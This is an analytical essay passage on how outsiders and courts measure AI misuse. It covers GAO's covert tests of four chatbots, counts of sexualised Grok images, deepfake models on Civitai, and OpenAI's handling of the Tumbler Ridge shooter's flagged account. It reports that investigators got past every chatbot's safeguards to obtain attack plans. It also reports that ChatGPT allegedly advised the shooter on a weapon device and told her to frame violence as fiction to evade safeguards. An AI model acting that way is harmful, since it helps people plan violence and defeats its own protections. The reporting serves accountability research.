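Companies also worry about trade secrets, but they already show confidential records to financial auditors and possible buyers, and every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed gives auditors some privileged access. An audit of misuse detection would need details of how the company catches offenders, but not the model's weights or training methods. Leaked details of detection methods could help criminals, so the auditor could publish the error rate and keep those details private.

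The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) raises the problem of auditors being paid by the companies they grade. The randomised trial supports that concern. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund audits instead, but they do not recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on which works best. Insurers have good reason to measure risks accurately, but mainly the risks they cover. If stalking victims rarely win damages, an insurer has little reason to pay for counting those victims.

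The people promoting audits have interests too. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo. AVERI's backers include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI developers, according to The Decoder. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute is not mainly an auditor, though it plans pilot audits. Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assurance, criticises the White House agreement in *Schellman CEO* and asks who audits the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body that can inspect auditors and withdraw their credentials, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

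A poor audit could also do harm by falsely reassuring people. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed standards go out of date so quickly that creating them can be worse than useless. ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to handle images in less than a year, so a standard written for the first version would soon have missed important risks. The paper proposes a permanent board to keep updating audit methods. It would also help if an audit's conclusions expired when the system changed, provided the public was told.

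Even a current audit can be misread. A company might quote a Level 1 auditor's finding of "no evidence" as proof that its customers are not stalking anyone. A conclusion that gave the measurement would be harder to misuse, such as "the company detected between 46% and 66% of serious misuse last year, and we could not examine resellers' logs".

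## Studies by outsiders without the company's help

An auditor needs the developer's permission to read unflagged conversations. Without it, outsiders can still use a chatbot as any customer would, count the images it posts in public, or search download sites for altered versions of a model. They see much less than an auditor with confidential access, but the company does not control what they ask or publish.

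### Covert tests of four chatbots

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The agency wanted to know how someone could use AI already on the market to endanger national security or cause economic harm.

The investigators picked the four chatbots with the most users. After talking to experts, they chose two scenarios: an attack meant to kill many people and an attack on infrastructure meant to cause economic damage. They randomly assigned each chatbot to one scenario and asked it for help with planning in spring 2026. They checked the answers through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who also advised them on which parts they could check safely.

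All four chatbots produced information that could help a malicious person plan and carry out an attack, and each took less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them each time. GAO says the information was not new, but that the chatbots turned it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Every test used a chatbot, so confirming the time saved would require a comparison with people working without one.

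GAO did not reveal which chatbot produced which result, so readers cannot compare the four. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO withheld details to prevent misuse and shared its findings with the companies on request. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests, so readers cannot tell whether the same requests would still work at the end of 2026. But because the tests were covert, the companies could not prepare for them, and the investigators probably met the same safeguards as ordinary customers.

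### What one success can prove

A single successful test proves that a kind of misuse is possible, which may be enough to make it foreseeable. All four companies commented on GAO's report before its release in November, so none could now say it had never imagined a customer using its chatbot to plan such an attack. This evidence mainly helps people who suffer the same general type of harm. It would do little for the woman whose former partner traced her with the people-finding app. A researcher could test that app by checking whether it gives out the new address of a volunteer who has recently moved.

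ABC News reports that the investigators ran the experiment once with each chatbot. The safeguards failed in all four tests. If all four chatbots' safeguards were equally likely to fail against a tester this persistent, that likelihood is probably above 47%, because at any lower rate, four failures in four tests would happen less than 5% of the time.

Failed attempts are harder to interpret. If a tester tries n times and always fails, the success rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

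1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 failures that is 14%, which would not be much comfort to someone whose former partner is willing to keep trying.

Neither kind of result shows how often the harm happens, because

attacks = people who try × share who get usable help × share who carry out the plan

GAO's tests concern only the second factor, and its investigators may have been more skilled than most people who would try to plan such attacks. They would have got the same results whether ten people a year were trying or 10,000. The tests therefore cannot supply P, the probability of harm in Judge Hand's formula.

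If the user had been a real attacker, the safeguards' reactions could have mattered in court even though they failed to stop the plan. A company that refused a user's requests, suspended the account and then let the same person continue would have a dated record showing that it had warning about that person.

### Counting the images Grok posted

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on Musk's social network, X. Anyone on X can reply to a photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result in the same thread. The third party is the user who makes the request, and the person in the photo is affected. *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) describes a musician in Rio de Janeiro who posted a picture of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. The next day she found users asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini.

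*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, traces the surge in requests for such images to December 31, 2025, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that day through January 8, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

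Conger and colleagues used two AI models to classify a large sample of these images and reviewed a selection by hand. They also report a separate estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) gives an earlier count, made on January 2 for another non-profit, AI Forensics.

| Study | Dates of images sampled | Sample | What it counted | Share of sample |
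|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25–January 1 | 20,000 | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7 | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | December 29–January 8 | 20,000 | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% |

To estimate a total, researchers scale up from the sample:

estimated total = all images × (matching images in sample ÷ images in sample)

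CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample of 20,000, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. If the same share held across the 4.6 million images Grok made in those 11 days, about three million were sexualised. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to an estimate of more than 23,000. The share found by The Times gives an estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women over the nine days it covered.

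### How far off the estimates could be

If the sample is random, the 95% margin of error on a share p from n images is about

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin of error for CCDH's 65% is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images out of three million. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but 23,000 is near the middle of that range, so the true number could be lower. CCDH also counted people in swimwear as sexualised, so some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

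The margin of error doesn't account for classification mistakes. If an AI classifier mistook adults for children in 0.1% of 20,000 images, it would add 20 false cases, so people need to check rare findings by hand. Bouchaud checked the images that seemed to show minors and identified 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire.

CCDH's total of three million sexualised images is higher than the Times's 1.8 million partly because it includes men and children. If women made up 81% of CCDH's total, as they did of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, about 2.4 million of the images would show women, which is still well above the Times's figure. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the dates, the classifiers or what each study considered sexual. The Times described its estimate as conservative.

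The totals may also include people who agreed to the image, because CCDH did not assess consent, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok were to someone else's post. That figure covers all requests, including harmless questions, but it suggests that few users were asking Grok to alter their own photos.

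Even by the Times's lower estimate, Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so these uncertainties are small relative to the finding.

### Why outsiders could measure a rate

Grok posted both harmless and harmful images publicly on X, so researchers could calculate what share were harmful. Companies leave out the comparable total when they publish ban counts. Researchers could also see the request and often the original photo, which helped them judge whether a user was sexualising a real person.

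Outsiders see a private chatbot's images only when somebody shares them. Conger and colleagues note that X's new limits in January did not apply to Grok's own app or website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. A fall in the public count could therefore mean that users had stopped or had moved to the app.

Most misuse leaves no public output. If a customer of the people-finding app gets a woman's address, nobody outside the firm can see the search, let alone the total number of searches.

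### A count after X's restrictions

X limited Grok's image feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical barriers meant to stop it from undressing people in images on January 14, according to The Independent. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how much abuse remained. From February 19 to March 27, the Delft University researchers used ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times and save the newest conversations. They collected about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, but the images from 1,436 of these were no longer available.

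An AI model examined the remaining 50,041 and flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and received it. One researcher then read all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The team used a single reader to limit the number of people exposed to disturbing images. In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without those, the rate is 2.94%.

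The true rate could be higher. To check the AI model, three researchers labelled 200 conversations, and the model missed fewer than 2% of the cases they identified. But half of those 200 came from the 5% of conversations that the model had flagged, so the check is much weaker evidence about the 95% it had cleared. If one in 100 cleared conversations was a real case, the model missed about 470 cases, and the true rate was about 4%. The missing images add uncertainty because X or its users may have deleted some of them for being abusive.

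The choice of denominator also changes how serious the problem looks. The same 1,526 cases are 3% of the conversations with an image but less than 0.1% of all Grok conversations in the sample. The 839 users responsible were 4.2% of those who had asked for images. X could truthfully quote the lowest figure, but the harm to the people pictured would be the same.

CCDH counted any image that looked sexual to reach its 65%, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled to reach their 3%. Fontana and colleagues also have no comparable data from before X's restrictions, so they warn against crediting the restrictions with a drop. The gap between the two figures is so large that the rate probably did fall, but these studies don't show by how much.

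The count is better evidence that the restrictions had gaps. X had said in January that it would stop users from editing real people into revealing clothing. More than a month later, Fontana and colleagues still found cases throughout the period, and the most common requests were for more revealing clothes or sexualised outfits. Many users requested a series of small edits, each of which might look harmless by itself. The researchers therefore recommend that safeguards examine the whole conversation, including the original photo, before Grok posts anything.

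In the same data, nine users accounted for about a fifth of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat users for more than half. This suggests a simpler measure. After a user's first few requests, X had information about that person and could have blocked their later requests.

### How X and governments responded

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, January 3, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. A chatbot writes that account's replies, so the post is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew. Conger and colleagues received no answer from either company.

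A spokesperson for X told reporters that the company removes illegal content and permanently suspends the accounts responsible. According to TechSpot, X said it would punish people who use Grok to create illegal material just as it punishes those who upload it. Treating the user as the wrongdoer is fair, but it doesn't settle whether X and xAI took reasonable care. If they should have foreseen the misuse, the users' guilt may not excuse them.

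There were warning signs. TechSpot notes that xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content the previous August. One expert told Vicens and Satter he had warned that the tool was "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised". By January 2, a week before the first restriction, Bouchaud could find the problem by collecting public posts. X could have done the same with far better data.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on January 15. Some images stayed available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts.

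Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia, the United States, France, Australia and Brazil opened investigations. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. Some countries also blocked Grok. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) singles out Malaysia and says that new safeguards later led some countries to lift their bans.

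An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had, and calls the Commission's investigation "a critical stress test" for the Digital Services Act. The Commission's case relies partly on the act's existing duty to assess risky new features before launch.

### Models built to imitate particular people

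xAI could change the service that Grok's users depended on, but other people make sexual images with open-weight models on their own computers, where researchers cannot count the images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted the models instead.

To make a deepfake model, someone trains an open image generator further on photos of one person. The usual method is quick and cheap because it adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the originals unchanged. According to some guides, 20 photos and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer are enough. The creator can then upload the result for others to download.

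Hawkins and colleagues collected data on every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. Almost all of these models were for making realistic images of identifiable people. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with a total of 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Of the 100 most popular, 97 were of women. Not all the people were famous; one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

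The researchers then examined more closely 15,349 models based on two open generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and a larger site, Hugging Face. They left out models with very few downloads. They used names and descriptions to label by hand the models that targeted a real person.

| Original model | Altered versions examined | Versions targeting a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7%) |
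| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) |

About 96% of the targets were women. By December 2024, 44% of the small Flux add-ons on Civitai imitated a real person.

Download counts don't measure how many images people made or how many victims there were. One person might download 50 models and never use them, while another might make thousands of images with one. Many models may produce nothing sexual. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", though some creators probably hid a sexual purpose to stay within the site's rules. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, so they couldn't test what the models produced.

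The study also relies on creators to tag their own work, and it misses models that people keep private or share in closed groups. It shows that many people were making and seeking such models, but it does not give a rate of abuse. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the research, and Google sells closed image generators that compete with open ones. However, the counts came from public data that others could check at the time.

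### Why the original developer's reports miss them

Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux are image generators that people can download and alter. When someone uploads an altered version that imitates an actress, the developer has no account to ban and cannot see the prompts. Another person can then run that version on a home computer without contacting the developer.

The developer's tests have the same limit, since even a perfect refusal rate before release would be weak evidence of how the model behaves after somebody has trained it to comply.

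The developer can still learn that this kind of misuse exists, because it can search Civitai as easily as the Oxford team did. The number of new deepfake models on the site jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. After that, Black Forest Labs could reasonably expect people to misuse its next open model in the same way, even if it never learned the name of anyone in the pictures.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that developers remove more sexual images from their training data and add watermarks that identify the model. They acknowledge that users can often undo these measures once they have the model. A developer might therefore foresee the harm but have few ways to prevent it other than keeping the model closed.

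The sites that host altered models have more control because they hold the files and the uploaders' accounts. One Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, yet the researchers found almost 200 deepfake models there. Civitai barred sexual depictions of real people, but at the time of the study its rules did not clearly cover models that could produce them, so a creator could upload such a model with an innocent sample picture.

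Civitai enforced its rules on children more strictly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making realistic images of minors. A site seems able to enforce its rules when it looks for violations itself, but neither finding shows how many such models circulated elsewhere.

### What publication changed in face recognition

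The Times and CCDH published their estimates about Grok after X had restricted it, so those estimates cannot have prompted the first restrictions. Two older audits are better evidence of what publication can achieve.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photo. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The audit named the companies, and without it an employer or police force could have used one of these products without knowing that it made more errors for some groups than for others.

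Deb Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The three companies in the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it and cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

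The comparison suggests that public criticism led the named companies to improve. Five companies are too few to be sure, and those named might have improved anyway or tuned their products to this set of photos. But the second audit could measure change because it used the same test as the first. Counting Grok's images before and after January 14, using one definition, would have provided much better evidence on X's safeguards than the existing separate studies.

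### Legal risks for researchers

Outside researchers often have to break a company's rules to study it. Fontana and colleagues first asked X for data under Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request publicly available data to study systemic risks. After X declined in late 2025, the team collected the data through accounts it had created for the purpose, and acknowledged that this "likely did not comply" with X's rules. The researchers had approval from their university's ethics board and kept to about 3,000 requests a day to avoid overloading the site, but these precautions would not necessarily protect them from a lawsuit.

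Conger and colleagues report that Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over how it had collected data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026, when CCDH published its count of Grok's images. Even if the company loses, a lawsuit can use up a small organisation's money and time, and may discourage others.

Covert tests carry similar risks. GAO is a government agency acting at the request of Congress, but a university researcher who tried the same tests would probably break the companies' usage policies and could lose the accounts their other work depends on. Some tests are too legally risky for almost anyone. For example, in many countries it is a crime to create sexual images of children, even to find out whether a model will do it.

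Companies also have good reasons for restricting access, although they can give the same reasons when their real concern is embarrassment. A chatbot's developer cannot tell from a message whether the sender is a researcher or a terrorist, and an exemption for anyone who claims to be doing research would be easy to abuse. Data about posts can expose users who did nothing wrong, and a researcher's copy may survive after a user deletes the original. Details of a successful test can help attackers, which is why GAO withheld them.

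### Proposals for protected access

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that AI developers commit not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that developers could not reserve the protection for friendly researchers.

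Protecting researchers' accounts is difficult in a covert test, because a company that knows which accounts belong to researchers could treat them differently. A university or regulator could hold the list of accounts and confirm a researcher's identity only after the company suspends one. This would keep the test of the company's safeguards realistic and allow the researcher to get the account back.

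In Europe, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act already lets researchers request public data from large platforms, and vetted researchers can also apply through a national regulator for unpublished data. A platform can ask for changes to a request if sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

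These rights depend on the size and type of the service, so they would not help someone studying the people-finding app. A promise not to sue would help, because it would let a researcher test the app with a volunteer and publish the result. The researcher would still need the firm's search records to find out how many customers were looking for someone who did not want to be found.

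## Evidence that comes out after the harm: lawsuits, leaks and incident records

Records of what a company knew about a particular user normally stay inside the company. After a serious harm, some come out because employees talk to reporters, politicians demand answers and injured people sue. The fullest example so far concerns ChatGPT and the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The third party in this case is the shooter, who used ChatGPT.

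### The account that OpenAI banned

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. Over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought her messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

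Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it did not catch her.

On February 10, 2026, eight months after the ban, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The Government of British Columbia reports that another 27 people were wounded.

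Local police already knew her. The Journal reported that officers had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns.

### How the story came out

The public learned of the staff debate from the Journal's unnamed sources. OpenAI had contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, and it confirmed the ban when journalists asked. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* gives the company's reason for the ban as misuse of its models "in furtherance of violent activities".

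On February 26, after a meeting with Canadian ministers, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to the minister for AI, confirming the automated flag, the human review and the ban (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that, based on what staff could see in June, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for telling the police. She added that under its newer rules, OpenAI would now refer the same account to the police.

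O'Leary dated work on the new rules to "several months" earlier, so some of the change may have come before the shooting. If it did, OpenAI could have rechecked accounts it had banned under the old rules, and might have reported this one in time. The letter does not mention such a check. The dates also matter in court because American judges generally don't accept a precaution taken after an injury as proof of earlier carelessness, but that rule doesn't cover changes made before the injury.

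In March, the parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first lawsuit, alleging that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter. He called an apology "necessary to recognize the harm and irreversible loss" (Fortune, 2026). Days later, seven families sued the company and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco.

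Students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints on September 2. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation. The province sued later that month.

### What OpenAI confirms and what it disputes

| | OpenAI has confirmed | Plaintiffs allege | OpenAI's answer |
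|---|---|---|---|
| The conversations | Its systems flagged the account and staff reviewed it | Reviewers found a credible threat against real people | It found no credible and imminent planning |
| The decision | It considered telling the police and did not | Public relations executives overruled the safety team | Public relations played no part |
| The second account | She opened one after the ban | OpenAI did not enforce its protections | It learned of the account only after the shooting |
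| ChatGPT's replies | ChatGPT answered her over a long period | It encouraged her and produced violent content | ChatGPT refused many prompts and often recommended professional help, and the plaintiffs quote selectively |

The sharpest dispute is over who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the plaintiffs' claim that reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that the team under Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision and said the investigators report to him, not to Lehane.

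In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon rejects the claims about Lehane and political motives, but not the claim that some staff wanted to tell the police. The Journal's sources had also described that disagreement months before these complaints, so the claim is well supported.

The evidence about motive is much weaker. One complaint alleges that Lehane "or someone in his chain of command" made the decision, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their clients believe but cannot yet prove at first hand.

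In a court filing of December 7, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter over 1,800 times and suggested professional help over 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI added that she complained about updates in autumn 2025 and wrote that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

The drop suggests that the newer safeguards got in her way, but she may have found the same material elsewhere.

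The 1,800 refusals are hard to interpret without the number of harmful requests. ChatGPT refused 90% of them if she made 2,000, but only 30% if she made 6,000. It apparently gave some harmful answers. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on improving it, according to The Canadian Press. It also reportedly told her she could get past its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction.

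The figure may even help the plaintiffs, since each refusal suggests that the software detected a problem with a request. If hundreds of the refusals concerned violence and came from the second account, there were grounds for OpenAI's systems to flag her again months before the attack. The reported total does not separate refusals by account or subject.

### What published figures could have shown

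If OpenAI had published complete totals for bans and police referrals in the summer of 2025, the June decision would have added one ban and no referrals. Van Rootselaar's second account would have counted as an ordinary active user. OpenAI does not publish its total number of bans, so readers could not see even that one ban in a total.

The totals would have been the same if the banned user had been a novelist whose drafts had triggered a filter. They could not show that a dozen employees had argued about one person, or that some of them wanted to call the police.

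To find out what warning OpenAI had, an outsider needs the messages the reviewers read, their notes and recommendations, the written threshold at the time, and a record of who decided and why. The chat logs alone would not show how the staff interpreted what she wrote. The logs of the system that looks for returning users would show whether it came close to recognising her.

To judge how strong the warning was, an outsider would need her complete file, the number of other accounts that had alarmed staff as much as hers, and the number of those accounts whose users went on to hurt someone.

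### What a flag means before an attack

After an attack, the earlier flag looks like an obvious warning. Some invented numbers show how different it can look beforehand.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. An automated filter flags nine of the ten, along with 10,000 harmless people, such as crime writers, gamers and people venting anger. Staff then review every flagged account and keep 80% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones, which leaves about 7 attackers and 100 harmless people.

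share of remaining cases that are real = 7 ÷ (7 + 100) ≈ 7%

Because attackers are so rare, 14 out of 15 of the remaining cases are harmless, even though the filter and the reviewers in this example are both very good. If 100 users were planning attacks instead of ten, the same process would leave 72 attackers and 100 harmless people, so 42% of the remaining cases would be real.

Suppose one of the ten attackers strikes and reporters investigate. There is a 90% chance that they will find the company had flagged the account. But when the filter flagged it, the chance that the account belonged to an attacker was 9 in 10,009, or less than 0.1%. Anyone who mistakes the 90% for the chance that a flagged account belongs to an attacker will think the company ignored a near-certainty. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect because it leaves out the base rate, which here is the small share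 of users who are attackers.

The example does not clear OpenAI. It treats all 107 remaining cases alike, but Van Rootselaar's messages led about a dozen employees to debate calling the police. If only 20 of the 107 cases caused that much concern, and those 20 included five of the seven attackers, the chance that such a case involved an attacker would be 25%. A court or regulator would need OpenAI's records of comparable cases to estimate the true figure.

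### Where to set the threshold

A company can report more attackers by accepting more false alarms. The first two rows below show the figures from the example, and the third shows an invented result for a stricter rule.

| Whom the company reports to the police | Attackers reported, out of 10 | Harmless people reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged user | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
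| Every user whose case survives staff review | 7 | 100 | 7% |
| Only users who mention a target, a weapon and a time | 3 | 5 | 38% |

In June 2025, OpenAI required a "credible and imminent" risk of serious physical harm. Read literally, that is close to the strictest rule. Few people would call a threat credible if there was a 93% chance that the user was harmless, but in this example a company that acts only when the chance of harm is higher misses most of the attackers.

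Requiring danger to be "imminent" is also a problem because it excludes people at an early stage, when police, doctors and relatives have the most time to intervene. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban in June, when she may not yet have chosen a date.

OpenAI still uses almost the same words, but it no longer expects a user to have mentioned the target, means and timing, so outsiders can't tell from the wording where the threshold is. The number of referrals is more informative. OpenAI typically reported 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of a later Journal article. It reported over 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a yearly rate at least 27 times its earlier one. More users may explain part of the increase, but the main reason is probably that the company now reports less certain cases.

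### The case for telling the police sooner

A school shooting is so terrible that even a small chance of preventing one can justify many mistaken reports. In the example, the middle rule identifies four more attackers than the strictest rule and wrongly reports 95 more people, or about 24 for each extra attacker. If police can stop one in three of the attackers they hear about, the middle rule prevents about two attacks and the strictest rule about one.

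Police can also combine a report with information the company lacks. OpenAI's reviewers could read Van Rootselaar's messages but probably did not know that officers had once taken guns from her home, and the officers did not know about the messages. A case that looks 7% likely to a chatbot company might look far more serious, or turn out to be harmless, to someone with both pieces of information.

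The province goes further, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). That is possible, but nobody has shown that a call would have prevented the attack. The police had visited the home repeatedly without preventing it, and it is unknown what they would have done with a report in June 2025.

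### The privacy case against it

Under the middle rule, the police go after 100 harmless people to find seven attackers. Some of the 100 will be mentally ill, and an armed officer at the door can make a crisis worse. Others may end up in a police file that affects them for years. The consequences would be more serious still in countries where reports go to a security service that abducts journalists, rather than to a police force like the RCMP.

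OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause. Inshorts describes a meeting at which employees pressed for more reports and the legal team argued for users' privacy. But the plaintiffs say OpenAI feared setting "a precedent" that would oblige it to call the police every time its staff found a user planning violence, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

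Reporting more people could also drive dangerous users away. If four of the ten attackers switched to an open-weight model on their own computers, the filter and reviewers in the example would find only about four of the six who stayed, instead of seven of all ten. That is still more than the strictest rule finds, but by a much smaller margin. People who only have violent thoughts might also stop talking to a chatbot that could have persuaded them to get help.

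These objections are strongest against reporting every flagged user. Compared with the middle rule, that would identify two more attackers but also report 9,900 more harmless people. The objections are weaker against the middle rule, especially if the first step is a call from a trained crisis worker instead of a police visit. A company can also use a lower threshold for less intrusive steps. OpenAI, for instance, may notify the parents of a teenager in acute distress if their accounts are linked, and it has announced a similar feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact.

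A ban without a referral takes ChatGPT away from the user, but it also stops the company from monitoring that person unless it recognises them when they return. In this case, OpenAI lost track of someone its staff had already found alarming.

### What the courts can bring out

The lawsuits have brought out records that OpenAI would not release voluntarily. In September, British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history. By December, the province had attached the complete logs to its complaint, and the dispute had shifted to whether the public could read them.

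OpenAI and Altman asked for the logs to stay sealed, citing the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and a US law on stored electronic communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three reasons on December 3. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and OpenAI had not shown that the US law applies to ChatGPT. She allowed redactions only for instructions on making weapons and for the names of living people.

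Corley ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly on December 8, but the full logs remain sealed while the two sides negotiate. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* describes a 90-page complaint that goes through the conversations in detail. Readers can see the passages the plaintiffs selected but cannot yet check OpenAI's objection that those passages are misleading.

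OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. In September, it argued that the trial belongs in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the case involves local policing, mental-health care and gun law. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports OpenAI's view that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's. The province answers that OpenAI decided in the United States not to call the police.

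In its December motion, OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. It contrasts itself with a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". California's rule for therapists comes from a 1976 case in which a student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and then killed her. Nobody has reported that Van Rootselaar named a victim to ChatGPT in June 2025, and OpenAI was not treating her. But the company had set up a team to assess this kind of danger, and the law sometimes holds people to a protective task they have taken on.

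A judge considering such a motion assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would then have a legal case. A ruling for OpenAI on this point would therefore not confirm its account of the June decision. Either such a ruling or a settlement could end the lawsuits before anyone has to testify about who overruled whom. The public might then learn nothing more, even if a settlement compensated the families.

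Courts can obtain far more than one person's file. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to give newspaper companies 20 million ChatGPT logs, with identifying details removed, in a copyright case they brought. The earlier example of an audit used far fewer records, from 40,000 unflagged accounts. A similar disclosure order in a negligence case could help experts estimate how much dangerous use OpenAI's filters miss. But the newspapers received the logs under a protective order that limits how they can use them, and a similar restriction might keep the public from ever seeing the estimate.

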